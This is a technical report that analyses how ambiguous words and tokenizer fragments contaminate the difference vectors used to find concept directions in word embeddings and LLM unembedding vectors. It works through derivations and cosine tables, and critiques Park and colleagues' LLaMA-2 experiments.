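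Some words are spelled alike in English and French but differ in meaning, such as "pain" (French for bread) and "chat" (French for cat). The English word belongs at the start of an English-to-French pair and the French word at the end, so you can't tell the language from the token alone. "Table" is an even clearer failure. It means the same in both languages, so the difference vector for its pair is zero, which is not a positive multiple of any direction. Tokens that are also fragments of longer words cause a related problem.

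**King and queen.** "King" and "queen" form a male-to-female counterfactual pair only when they mean monarchs, although cards and chess also have a king and a queen. No card has the king's rank and a woman's picture, so among cards you cannot change the sex without also changing the rank. The chess pieces differ in how they move, and only their names suggest a sex.

### What the odds between two tokens measure

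One can reply that none of this matters to the mathematics. The log-odds between "queen" and "king" exist in every context, whatever the words mean. That is true, but they measure a contest between tokens. Suppose a model's probabilities for the next word break down like this (the numbers are invented):

| | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Card | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total for the token | 0.14 | 0.32 |

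The token "queen" is more than twice as likely as "king", but a male monarch is twice as likely as a female one. Someone who uses the score to tell whether the monarch is male or female therefore gets the wrong answer. The score is still fine for someone who only wants to make one token more likely than the other.

### Restricting the contexts

When Park and colleagues explain their result in words, they add that the context might be "about a monarch". If every context under study rules out the playing-card sense, the sum over senses has only one term per token, so the token odds equal the concept odds. This makes the pair usable, but limits the result to those contexts.

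The restriction changes what a score means but leaves the vector the same. One could go further and keep only the part of the vector that lies in the span of the λ(x) from monarch contexts, since the rest has no effect on the odds there. In one of their theorems, Jiang and colleagues use a similar projection onto the contexts that leave the concept open, but they don't consider applying it to senses.

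The concept also depends on the chosen contexts. A researcher with a male-to-female direction for monarchs would have to test whether it also holds for, say, animals. Directions in image models can fail this kind of test. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, computed directions in 46 models for changes such as two to three, separately for handwritten digits, fingers, dots and spheres. The direction always beat a random baseline within one kind of image, but across two kinds it did so in only 47% of cases, and in only 18% for dry to wet. They suggest that text makes the shared concept explicit, as in "old coin" and "old building", but a shared word doesn't always mean a shared concept, since the opposite of "old" is "young" for a man and "new" for a house.

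The context must also settle the sense before the word appears. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) contains sentence pairs that make the meaning clear to a reader, such as "The bright light illuminates the room" and "The small light package arrives soon". But in the second sentence "package" comes after "light", and a model that has only seen "The small" could still continue with "light blue". Most English adjectives have this problem because the noun usually follows them. Justeson and Katz used nouns and sentence structure to identify the sense of their adjectives in about three quarters of cases, with very few errors, but for "light" they could do so in only 36 of 98.

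Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object to "king" and "queen" for the same reason as Golechha and colleagues, and use pairs of prompts instead of pairs of words. For each pair, such as a truthful and an untruthful prompt, they subtract one of the model's contextual vectors from the other and scale the difference to a standard length. They then add up the scaled differences. A prompt can include enough context to make the sense clear, and it can express concepts like truthfulness that no single word carries. But they define a concept as any unit vector in a suitable space, so the choice of prompts alone determines which concept a vector stands for. Two prompts, like two words, can differ in several ways at once.

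### Pairs of senses

The definition below for ambiguous words is this report's own, suggested by the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' model. Each sense has a value for each concept that applies to it. Two senses form a counterfactual pair for the concept W if the first has W = 0, the second has W = 1, and they have the same values for all other concepts. A pair of tokens is clean for W if every sense of each token forms a counterfactual pair with a sense of the other. For example, "mole" and "moles" are clean for singular to plural, but "king" and "queen" are not clean for male to female.

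Whether a pair is counterfactual depends on what differs between the two senses, not on how they are related. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, point out that "brother" and "sister" are siblings as well as male and female counterparts, while "husband" and "wife" are married. Comparing the two differences assumes that the shared male-female relation dominates. Both pairs are valid under the definition above, because being a sibling does not change between "brother" and "sister", but this doesn't guarantee that their vector differences will be similar.

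The definition requires text in which someone has sorted each word's occurrences by sense. Justeson and Katz found a reliable way to do this without first deciding how many senses a word has. They collected sentences in which an adjective and one of its opposites describe the same noun. Of these, 64 contrasted old and young men, and none contrasted old and new men. In all 1,535 examples, the two adjectives had matching senses. But the examples came from only 1,487 sentences in a corpus of 1.5 million, about one in a thousand, and the method works only for words that have opposites.

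Some uses of a word are hard to assign to a single sense. As *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) points out, "I went to the bank" refers to both the institution and its building. This doesn't matter for the singular-to-plural concept, but for a concept that separates organisations from buildings, one would have to drop such sentences or group them separately.

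The senses must also stay separate until the subtraction. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) describes noun pairs chosen by WordNet sense, but each sense then appears as its most frequent word, which may have other senses. Newman-Griffis and colleagues started from medical concepts and likewise picked a common term for each. They could express only 606 of their 61,250 analogies entirely in single words. Even if text were perfectly sorted by sense, each token would still have only one unembedding vector, so separate vectors for its senses would have to come from somewhere else.

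### Separable senses, inseparable words

Park and colleagues illustrate causal separability with the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The example works for monarchs, but the queen in a French pack of cards is called "dame". The French counterpart of "queen" therefore depends on its sense, and no single word completes the set of four. Language and sex still vary freely among monarchs, as do language and rank among cards, but the word forms do not follow one pattern across both senses.

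Two corners can also share a word. Take the concept English to French and a second, rather artificial concept that changes the meaning from bread to suffering:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | bread | pain |
| Suffering | pain | douleur |

All four combinations exist, so the two concepts are separable at the level of senses, and a causal inner product should make their directions orthogonal. But γ(pain) − γ(bread) is both the difference between the French and English words for bread and the difference between the English words for suffering and bread. By Park and colleagues' definition, this vector must be a positive multiple of both concept directions, so the two directions are the same. No inner product can make a nonzero vector orthogonal to itself. The contradiction would disappear if the English "pain" and the French "pain" had separate vectors, but a model that uses the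 same token for both words has only one vector for them.

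## How an ambiguous word changes a difference vector

If a word's vector is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, we can use algebra to work out how an ambiguous word changes a difference vector. The formulas and numerical examples below are this report's derivations, not published findings. They treat the weighted sum as exact, although Arora and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.9 between the sum and the word's actual vector in their cleanest test. They apply to any vectors that are such sums, whether static or not.

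### Three effects

Let m be the vector of the first word's intended sense, and m + u the vector of the second word's intended sense. Then u represents the concept and m represents the content the two senses share. For "count" and "countess", m would represent the noble title and u the change from male to female. If neither word had another sense, subtracting the first word's vector from the second's would give exactly u.

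Now suppose the first word has a foreign sense b, meaning one that the researcher doesn't intend, and that the intended sense has weight p. With frequency weights, p is the share of the word's occurrences that have the intended sense. The word's vector is pm + (1 − p)b, and the difference is

(m + u) − [pm + (1 − p)b] = u + (1 − p)m − (1 − p)b

"Countess" minus "count" points from male to female, but also towards nobility and away from counting. If p = 0.5 and u, m and b are orthogonal unit vectors, a word with the vector m has a dot product of 0.5 with the difference, and a word with the vector b has −0.5. Using this difference to measure gender would therefore rate "duke" as more female than "calculate".

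If the second word is ambiguous too, with the same p and a foreign sense c, the difference is

[p(m + u) + (1 − p)c] − [pm + (1 − p)b] = pu + (1 − p)(c − b)

The shared content now cancels, but the concept shrinks and both foreign senses come in. If the weights differ, with p for the first word and q for the second, the result is

qu + (q − p)m + (1 − q)c − (1 − p)b

This formula contains all three effects of ambiguity. The concept gets weaker, because only a fraction q of the second word's uses carry it. Content shared by the two words remains in the difference when one word has its intended meaning more often than the other. Each word also contributes its unintended meaning. The terms in m, b and c together are the contamination of the difference vector.

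Some ambiguous pairs still give a difference vector that points in the right direction. If both words have the same foreign sense with the same weight, that sense cancels and leaves pu, which is shorter than u but points the same way. If the weights differ, the cancellation is incomplete. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the difference is 0.4u − 0.3m + 0.3b, whose cosine with u is only 0.69. In a pair such as "mole" and "moles", the foreign senses also differ by the plural, so c = b + u, and with equal weights the difference is u at full length.

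### How large the error is

The table gives the cosine between the difference vector and u, assuming that all the vectors involved have length one and are at right angles to each other. It also gives the share of words that would get a score with the wrong sign if word vectors pointed equally often in every direction. That share is the angle between the difference vector and u, divided by 180 degrees.

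| Weight of the intended sense | First word ambiguous: cosine | Wrong sign | Both words ambiguous: cosine | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 13% | 0.86 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 20% | 0.58 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 27% | 0.17 | 44% |

If two words each have their intended sense in a fifth of their occurrences, the direction computed from them is hardly better than chance for determining which side of the concept a word is on.

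If only the second word is ambiguous, the cosines are the same as when both are, because the example places the whole concept in the second word. This looks odd, since reversing a pair only changes the sign of the difference. Placing the concept there is reasonable for singular to plural, where the second word adds something to the first. For male to female, one could instead place the shared content halfway between the two senses, so that the first word carries −u/2 and the second +u/2. If this midpoint has length one and is perpendicular to u, one ambiguous word with p = 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.73, whichever word it is.

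The result also depends on how long m and b are compared with u. With one ambiguous word, the cosine is

1 / √(1 + (1 − p)²(‖m‖² + ‖b‖²))

if u has length one. The columns below show what happens when m and b are both shorter or longer than that.

| Weight of the intended sense | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Length 1.5 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
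| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Published cosines indicate realistic lengths. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, report a cosine of 0.77 between "man" and "woman" and 0.61 between "she" and "he" in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. If the vectors in each pair are equally long, each word is about 1.5 times as long as the difference in the first case and 1.1 times in the second. Assuming lengths of one is therefore slightly optimistic. This also makes choosing pairs harder, because two words that differ in little except the concept have a short difference vector, which a foreign sense of a given size distorts more.

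Related senses distort the difference vector less than unrelated ones. With one ambiguous word, the contamination is (1 − p)(m − b), which is small if b is close to m. For p = 0.5 and vectors of length one, the cosine with u is 0.82 when m and b are at right angles, 0.89 when the cosine between them is 0.5, and 0.95 when it is 0.8. Polysemy is much more common than homonymy, but by this formula each case of polysemy should distort the vector less.

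All these figures use frequency weights. If a foreign sense makes up 1% of the first word's occurrences, these weights give a cosine above 0.999. The logarithmic weights, with both constants again set to 0.1, give 0.88.

### What averaging removes

Researchers rarely rely on one pair, and Park and colleagues cite earlier work on word vectors that recommends averaging for a more consistent direction. Suppose that n pairs have the same u, that the first word in each is ambiguous with p = 0.5, and that the shared contents mᵢ and foreign senses bᵢ are unrelated from pair to pair. The mean difference is

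u + (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − p)(mᵢ − bᵢ)

The unwanted terms point in many different directions, so their average over n pairs shrinks like 1/√n. With 11 pairs, the number Park and colleagues had for male to female, the mean difference vector has a cosine of 0.98 with u.

If every pair contains the same foreign sense b, the terms for that sense sum to n(1 − p)b, so their average is still (1 − p)b. The cosine is then 0.89 for 11 pairs and cannot exceed 0.894, however many pairs are used.

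| Number of pairs | Unrelated contamination | Same foreign sense in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 63 | 0.996 | 0.89 |

Leaked content can accumulate in the same way. The words in a male-to-female list all refer to people. If the male words also had many uses that don't refer to people, and the female words had few, the mean would point partly from things to people. In the extreme case where all pairs have the same m and b, averaging changes nothing and the cosine stays at 0.82. In practice, a foreign sense will more often occur in only some of the pairs. If it occurs in 3 of 11, its term in the mean is 3/11 as long as it would be if the sense occurred in all of them.

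Systematic contamination can make the pairs agree better even as it moves their mean further from the concept. With p = 0.5 and one ambiguous word per pair, two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.67 if their contamination is unrelated and 0.83 if the same unintended sense contaminates both. The worse list would therefore score higher on Park and colleagues' test with left-out pairs.

Park and colleagues mention a related problem. The French words "bas" and "est" are tokens in their model's vocabulary, but the model also uses them as the first pieces of English words such as "basin" and "estuary". They write that this "gives a lot of noise" to their results. The content of the English words is indeed noise, since it differs from token to token and should average out. But in all these English uses, the token is a piece of a longer word. If the French tokens in the list are pieces of other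 words more often than the English ones are, the English-to-French direction will also point partly from whole words to fragments.

The average of the differences equals the average of the second words' vectors minus the average of the first words' vectors, so it doesn't depend on how the words are paired. A sense foreign to the concept therefore enters the mean whatever the word's partner is, and it can cancel against the same sense in another pair.

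Pairing does matter for methods that examine each difference separately, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) studied such directions for seed words, the hand-picked words used to define a scale of social bias. In a reproduction, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), the correctly paired seeds separated male from female words, but after shuffling, "mother" and "boyfriend" were at the same end of the scale. The shuffled differences no longer cancelled the content that the members of a true pair share. An ambiguous word causes a milder version of this problem, since part of its partner's content remains uncancelled.

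### What whitening does to the contamination

Whitening, the rescaling behind the causal inner product, is linear and invertible, so it cannot remove a term from a sum. It transforms u, m and b separately, and the difference vector remains a sum of the three transformed vectors with the same weights. Their lengths and the angles between them change.

In the simplest case, each of the three vectors lies along an axis of the covariance matrix, and whitening divides it by the vocabulary's standard deviation along that axis. A foreign sense therefore shrinks relative to the concept if the vocabulary varies more along its axis than along u, and grows if the vocabulary varies less. The table assumes one ambiguous word, p = 0.5, vectors of length one before whitening, and the same variance along m as along u.

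| Variance along b, compared with u | Cosine with the concept after whitening |
|---|---|
| Four times as large | 0.87 |
| Equal | 0.82 |
| A quarter as large | 0.67 |

We found no published measurement of which case is more typical. *Concepts Whisper* offers a hint. In its four small models, the differences between concept pairs lay along higher-variance axes than the differences between random tokens. If foreign senses resemble random tokens in this respect, whitening would tend to enlarge the contamination. But the gap was modest, and foreign senses are not a random sample of the vocabulary. A sense from a large field of words, such as sport, may well lie along a high-variance axis, while one from a small field, such as chess, may not.

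If the vectors do not lie along the axes, whitening also changes the angles between them. An unintended sense whose vector was at right angles to the concept's vector can then partly reinforce or cancel it.

The inner product does not affect the measurement of a concept, because the score λ(x)·γ̄_W does not use it. The score is exactly as contaminated as the word vectors are. The inner product does matter for interventions. Park and colleagues add the vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W to the context embedding, so a male-to-female direction that contains −(1 − p)b also lowers the scores of words close to b. In the example of "count", making the output more female would make words about counting less likely, and the effect would be larger if b lay along a low-variance axis.

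### One foreign sense in two directions

Contamination can also make two separable concepts look related. Suppose the first words of two long lists share a foreign sense b with weight 0.5, and all other unwanted components average out. The two directions are then u₁ − 0.5b and u₂ − 0.5b. If u₁, u₂ and b have length one and are at right angles, the cosine between the directions is 0.20, far above the roughly 1/64 typical of random vectors in LLaMA-2. Whitening also changes this cosine, to 0.50 if the variance along b is a quarter of that along the two concepts, and to 0.06 if it is four times as large. If b belongs to the first words in one list and the second words in the other, the cosine is negative.

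Lists for different concepts often share words. In Park and colleagues' examples, "bad" comes first in pairs for comparatives ("worse"), superlatives ("worst") and infrequent synonyms ("terrible"), and "accept" comes first in pairs for several verb forms. Because such a word is first in each pair, any unrelated meaning it has contributes to all of these directions with the same sign. Any other peculiarity of its vector would do the same, even if the word has only one meaning.

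Park and colleagues found that their capitalisation direction overlapped with three of their four language directions, the exception being French to Spanish. They suggest this may be because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have their own. This is plausible, but an inner product alone doesn't show whether the overlap comes from such a relationship or from an unintended meaning that the two word lists share. Testing this would require removing the shared or ambiguous words and checking whether the overlap remains.

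### Measurements on seed words

Research on gender bias provides the most direct measurements of how much pairs for the same concept disagree. Zhang and colleagues took ten standard pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy", and computed the cosines between their difference vectors. The average was 0.5. Random pairs averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the ten pairs clearly have something in common.

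If the parts these vectors don't share are unrelated from pair to pair, the mean of ten of them, each scaled to length one, would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction (calculated here from the paper's figure, not reported in the paper). Averaging would then recover the shared direction closely, but that direction may not be the concept's, because it would include any contamination common to all ten vectors.

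Difference vectors from single word pairs did much worse. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions by taking the dot product of each profession's vector with a pair's difference vector, scaled to length one. "Surgeon" scored as male with "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions had scores with the same sign for all ten pairs. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" changed the sign for 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%. If professions were spread evenly over all directions, sign changes in 28% of them would mean a cosine of about 0.63 between the two difference vectors.

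The ambiguity of "king" and "queen" could produce a cosine like that, but the two pairs also differ in rank, formality and the kinds of text they appear in. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to such connotations and to how sensitive a dot product is to small changes in the vectors. They do not mention ambiguity as a cause.

One of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of ambiguity. It compared each pair with its capitalised form, which has separate vectors in the Google News data, and measured their agreement on the professions with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement). On a measure based on cosines, "she" and "he" agreed with "She" and "He" at 0.65, but "gal" and "guy" agreed with "Gal" and "Guy" at only 0.03. A change of sense is an obvious possible explanation, since "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names. However, "female" and "male"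 reached only 0.38, even though capital letters give them no new meaning. Capitalised words occur more often in headlines and titles, which could lower the agreement for every pair.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested whether a word's ambiguity affects the reliability of its bias score. They trained static vectors 32 times for each combination of text collection and algorithm, changing only the random starting point, and checked whether words kept their scores. The number of senses a word has in WordNet made almost no difference. Its standardised effect on reliability was −0.0012, and leaving it out of the model reduced the explained variance by 0.0002. The stability of the word's own vector had an effect of 0.0457, and leaving it out reduced the explained variance by 0.1020.

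We can learn little about contaminated directions from this result, for three reasons. Du and colleagues counted the senses of the words they scored, not of the words in the gender pairs. They also controlled for the stability of each vector, which earlier studies had linked to ambiguity, so the control may have hidden part of any effect of ambiguity. Most importantly, if an unintended sense makes up 30% of a word's occurrences, it does so in every training run on the same text, so the contamination would repeat and the scores would look reliable. Du and colleagues say they tested whether the measures are consistent, not whether they measure the right thing.

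Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers and found that the choice of seeds changes the measured bias. They compared several lists of female words with a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies. They warn that words chosen for one collection of texts can differ in frequency and meaning in another. The formula with frequency weights supports this warning, because p depends on the texts. "Queen" usually means a monarch in biographies and a chess piece in chess columns, so the unintended sense can affect the same pair's difference vector very little in one collection and a lot in another. Multiple senses cannot fully explain their result, however, because one of the lists consisted of words such as "baker", "nanny" and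 "librarians", which differ from "woman" and "she" in much more than their number of senses.

### Measurements on analogies

Word analogy tests use the same subtractions, but their accuracy is hard to use as evidence here because it depends on much besides the difference vector. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) reports that reversing an analogy changed the accuracy substantially, although it changed only the sign of the difference vector. Plural analogies may succeed just because a plural lies close to its singular. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the differences for pairs in the same relation are not similar enough to support the arithmetic the test requires. A list with many ambiguous words could therefore have low accuracy for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

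In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) clustered difference vectors by similarity instead of using the analogy test. They had 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. The best vectors scored about 0.36 on a scale where 1 means that the clusters match the relations perfectly. Inflections such as "know" and "knew" formed tight groups. The method assumes that each pair belongs to exactly one relation, which is false for a pair like "walk" and "walks", since both words can be nouns or verbs. But some of the relations are also very loose, such as the one between "song" and "emotion", so it is unclear how much ambiguity contributed to the modest score.

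A search found no studies that compare ambiguous with unambiguous pairs for the same concept. The closest results concern single words or other tasks. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) matches words in language models' vector spaces to a reference space and reports worse matches for words with four or more meanings. This suggests that ambiguity affects a word's position, but it doesn't show what happens when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. *Robust Handling of Polysemy via Sparse Representations* (2018) creates ambiguity of a known kind by replacing every "cat" and every "Denver" in a text with "CatDenver". It uses these merged words to test how well a program can extend a short list of examples, but its analogy test uses ordinary words.

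## Ambiguous tokens in the unembedding vectors of language models

The formulas for difference vectors apply to a language model only if its unembedding vectors are also weighted sums over senses. Arora and colleagues' proof concerns static vectors and does not cover γ(y), the fixed vector that a language model uses to score token y. The proof assumes that topics come from a Gaussian distribution, whereas a language model computes its context embeddings λ(x) with a large network that is trained together with γ(y). Still, the training update for γ(y) leads to a similar sum. The two derivations below are this report's own, and their results differ greatly on how much a rare sense counts.

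### Contexts weighted by prediction error

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P(next token | x) over all N positions in the training text. Suppose it also applies weight decay, a penalty of (μ/2)‖γ(y)‖² that keeps each token's vector short. At a single position, the gradient of the loss with respect to γ(y) is −(1[y is next] − P(y|x)) λ(x), where 1[y is next] equals 1 if y really comes next and 0 if it does not. When training has settled at a stationary point, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so

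γ(y) = (1/μN) Σ_x (1[y is next] − P(y|x)) λ(x)

The bracket is the model's prediction error. If the model gave y a probability of 0.3, the context enters the sum with weight 0.7 when y comes next and −0.3 when another token does. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, describe the same tendency informally, saying that a word's output vector should end up close to the contexts that the word follows and far from the others.

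Because this is a sum over contexts, we can group the contexts by the sense that y would have in them. If all contexts for sense s have roughly the same embedding c_s, then

γ(y) ≈ (1/μN) Σ_s e_s c_s

where e_s is the number of times y occurred in that sense, minus the number of times the model's probabilities would lead one to expect. Suppose "tie" occurred 900 times as clothing and 100 times as a drawn match, and the model's probabilities add up to 870 and 80. The shortfalls are 30 and 20, so the weights have a ratio of 3 to 2. Under Arora and colleagues' Theorem 2 the ratio would be 9 to 1. Frequency still matters, because a common sense has more occurrences to fall short on, but a sense that the model predicts poorly gets more weight than its frequency alone would give it. If the model predicts the word too often in one sense, that sense even gets a negative weight.

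### The shortest vector that scores high enough

The other derivation ignores how training proceeds and considers only what γ(y) has to achieve. In the contexts for each sense s, the token needs a score of at least τ_s to be as likely as it should be. Among all vectors that satisfy these conditions, weight decay favours the shortest. If the embeddings c_s have length one and are at right angles to each other, that vector is

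γ(y) = τ₁c₁ + τ₂c₂ + …

The weights depend weakly on how predictable the word is in each sense's contexts, and not on how often each sense occurs. If 32,000 other tokens each score zero, a word has a probability of 50% with a score of 10.4 and 5% with a score of 7.4. So if the word's probability is 50% in one sense's contexts and 5% in the other's, the second sense would still have 72% of the first sense's weight.

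Related senses behave differently because their contexts are similar. Suppose c₁ and c₂ have a cosine of 0.8 and the first sense requires a score of 10.4. The part of the vector for the first sense then already scores 8.3 in the contexts of the second. If the second sense requires only 7.4, it adds nothing to the vector. By this argument, the rare senses of homonyms have large weights, while the rare senses of polysemous words often have none.

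The two derivations describe the same equation at different strengths of weight decay. The table shows this for a word with two senses whose contexts are at right angles. One sense has 100 times as many contexts as the other, and the word comes next in half of the contexts for each. The 32,000 other tokens again score zero. The word's score in the contexts for one sense is then the solution of

score = A × (0.5 − P(y|x)), where A = (share of all contexts) × ‖λ‖² / μ

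| A for the common sense | Score, common sense | Score, rare sense | Weight of the rare sense relative to the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 0.96 |

With strong decay (the first row), the senses' weights are proportional to their frequencies, but the model gives the word a probability of about 0.005% even in contexts for its common sense, where the correct probability is 50%. With weak decay (the last row), the model predicts both senses well and their weights are almost equal. So if a model can predict a word in contexts for a rare sense, the word's vector probably contains a large component for that sense. This follows from the softmax rule, regardless of how the model learned the vector.

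An intervention experiment by Park and colleagues provides a small piece of evidence that one unembedding vector can serve several meanings of a word. They had ChatGPT-4 write contexts for "king" and kept the 15 in which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. Two of these are about lions, such as "The lion is the", and one is about a deck of cards. With the same vector γ(king), "king" therefore scored higher than every other token in contexts about rulers, animals and cards. These contexts may have much in common, however, because calling a lion a king is a metaphor from royalty and the card context mentions a queen.

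The choice between frequency weights and equal weights strongly affects concept directions. Under frequency weights, a foreign sense that makes up 1% of the first word's occurrences hardly changes the difference vector. With equal weights, the foreign sense remains at full strength after the content shared by the two words cancels. If the vector for the foreign sense is perpendicular to the intended concept vector and equally long, the cosine between the difference vector and the intended concept vector is then 0.71.

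### Idealisations and related results

Both derivations treat the context embeddings as given, but the network learns them together with the token vectors. It could give every context in which "tie" is likely a component that encodes only that "tie" comes next, whatever the sense. Then γ(tie) would consist mostly of this component, and the difference between two token vectors would contain components specific to each token instead of their foreign senses. The network could also make λ(x) longer in the contexts for a rare sense, so that a small component of γ(y) is enough for a high score. Models such as LLaMA-2 limit this lengthening by rescaling the final vector to a roughly constant length.

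Real training also differs from the formula. It usually stops before reaching a stationary point. Common optimisers such as AdamW apply weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss and rescale that gradient for each coordinate, which changes the weights. In some models, including Gemma-2B, a token's unembedding vector also serves as its input vector. The stationary formula implies that the unembedding vectors should add up to zero over the vocabulary, because the prediction errors at any position do, and this is easy to check on a real model.

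Jiang and colleagues proved a result close to the shortest-vector argument. They hold the context embeddings fixed and train the token vectors by gradient descent on a simplified loss with exponential terms. For a given concept, the difference between the two token vectors in each counterfactual pair then converges to the same direction. This happens because gradient descent on such a loss approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest vector that separates two groups of points by a given distance. Multiplying the loss for one group by a constant, as if that group were more frequent, would not change this limit. But their model gives each token a single list of concept values, which excludes ambiguous words. The limit also requires the context to determine the concept with certainty, while real text usually allows several next words.

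### Reading a concept and changing it

A foreign sense can do little harm when a researcher measures a concept and more when the researcher uses the same direction to change the output. Suppose the direction from male to female is u − κb, where u is the concept and b is the counting sense of "count". The score of a context is

λ(x)·(u − κb) = λ(x)·u − κ λ(x)·b

A text about the nobility doesn't involve counting, so λ(x) may be orthogonal to b. In that case, the last term is zero and the contaminated direction gives exactly the right score. We can't expect λ(x) to be exactly orthogonal, since the model also has to make words like "calculate" unlikely there. But if λ(x)·b has the same value in all texts about the nobility, it shifts their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The measurement goes wrong in other contexts, for example if an article about counting votes scores as male.

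To change the output, Park and colleagues add a multiple α of Cov(γ)⁻¹(u − κb) to λ(x). This changes the score of any token w by

α γ(w)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (u − κb)

The context x does not appear in this expression, so the effect is the same even when x is orthogonal to b. Suppose that κ = 0.5 and α = 4, and that u and b have length one and are at right angles after whitening. The odds of the female word in a clean pair then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, while a word with the vector b becomes about 7 times less likely compared with unrelated words. Nobody would notice this drop after "The duke and the", where such words are already improbable. If the foreign sense belonged to the second word of the pair, words with the vector b would instead become about 7 times more likely. With α = 12 they would become about 400 times more likely, and the researcher would start to see words about counting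 in the output.

For the same reason, changing the final context embedding cannot target just one sense of a word. Adding the male-to-female vector changes the odds of "queen" over "king" by the same factor after the sentence about a deck of cards as after "Long live the".

These odds are also a poor test for contamination. If a researcher computes the direction from a single pair with difference vector d, the log-odds for that pair change by α dᵀCov(γ)⁻¹d, which is positive whatever d contains. If the direction is averaged over 11 pairs, the change is no longer guaranteed to be positive, but each pair's contribution to the average still raises that pair's own odds.

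The most likely next words after an intervention are more informative. For the context "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top five at the highest intervention strength were "woman", "queen", "female", "her" and "member". For "The prince matured and eventually became the", they were "queen", "woman", "lady", "wife" and "em", a fragment that begins "emperor". None of these words relates to cards, chess or bees. This is mildly reassuring, but all the contexts with published lists are about monarchs, so words related to cards, chess or bees were improbable even before the intervention. Measuring how the intervention changes the probabilities of "ace", "bishop" and "hive" would be a better test.

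### What the LLaMA-2 experiments can detect

Park and colleagues' test with left-out pairs (2023, 2024) is the main evidence that unembedding vectors contain concept directions. Only one of the 27 concepts, "thing to part", failed the test, although an appendix uses the looser wording "some concepts, such as" this one.

One of the 21 pairs for the concept thing to colour is "ant" and "black". This is hardly a counterfactual pair, because changing one property of an ant cannot turn it into black. The list still passed. All its first words are things and all its second words are colours, so every difference points from things to colours. Thing to part lacks such a contrast, because a bus and its seats are both physical objects. This would explain why thing to colour passed and thing to part failed, even if ambiguity played no role. A direction can therefore pass because the two columns of its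 list differ in category, in frequency or in an unintended sense.

Tokenization adds another kind of ambiguity. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 tokens and splits many words, such as "princess", which becomes "prin" and "cess". Park and colleagues could leave such words out, but they had no remedy for French words such as "bas" and "est" that are also the beginnings of longer English words.

The use of "est" as a fragment of English words affects γ(est) as a meaning in another language would. Whenever the training text contains "estrogen", the model has to predict "est" in an English context, and that context is added to the sum for γ(est). About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, so these uses may have a large weight in the vectors of French words. "Est" is also ambiguous within French. Park and colleagues translate it as "east", but it far more often means "is".

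A larger vocabulary would help with fragments, because more words would have their own token. It would not separate the senses of "king", since tokenization depends only on spelling. Park and colleagues repeated part of their work on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, and again found that most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. But they show only inner products for Gemma, which are weak evidence about contamination.

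Lee and colleagues list a later study by Park and others (2025) on the final layer of LLaMA-3 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The study extends the theory from word pairs to nested categories, such as mammals within animals. It therefore depends less on counterfactual pairs, but it tests hierarchy rather than word senses.

### Why right angles prove little

Golechha and colleagues objected that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Whitening strengthens this effect because it makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The average squared cosine between any fixed direction and the token vectors, measured from their mean, is then about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In LLaMA-2, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/64, whatever the direction means.

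Contamination hardly affects the typical cosine between two concept directions. Suppose each direction includes an unwanted component three times as long as the concept itself, and the two unwanted components are unrelated. Each direction then has a cosine of only 0.32 with its concept, but the typical cosine between the two directions is still about 1/64. A table of inner products would therefore look as good as if both directions were clean. Contamination can show up in such a table only if two directions share it.

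Park and colleagues also report a sanity check that seems to provide independent support. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed how strongly it scores on the male-to-female and on the English-to-French intervention vector, and found the two scores uncorrelated. But the covariance of these scores is

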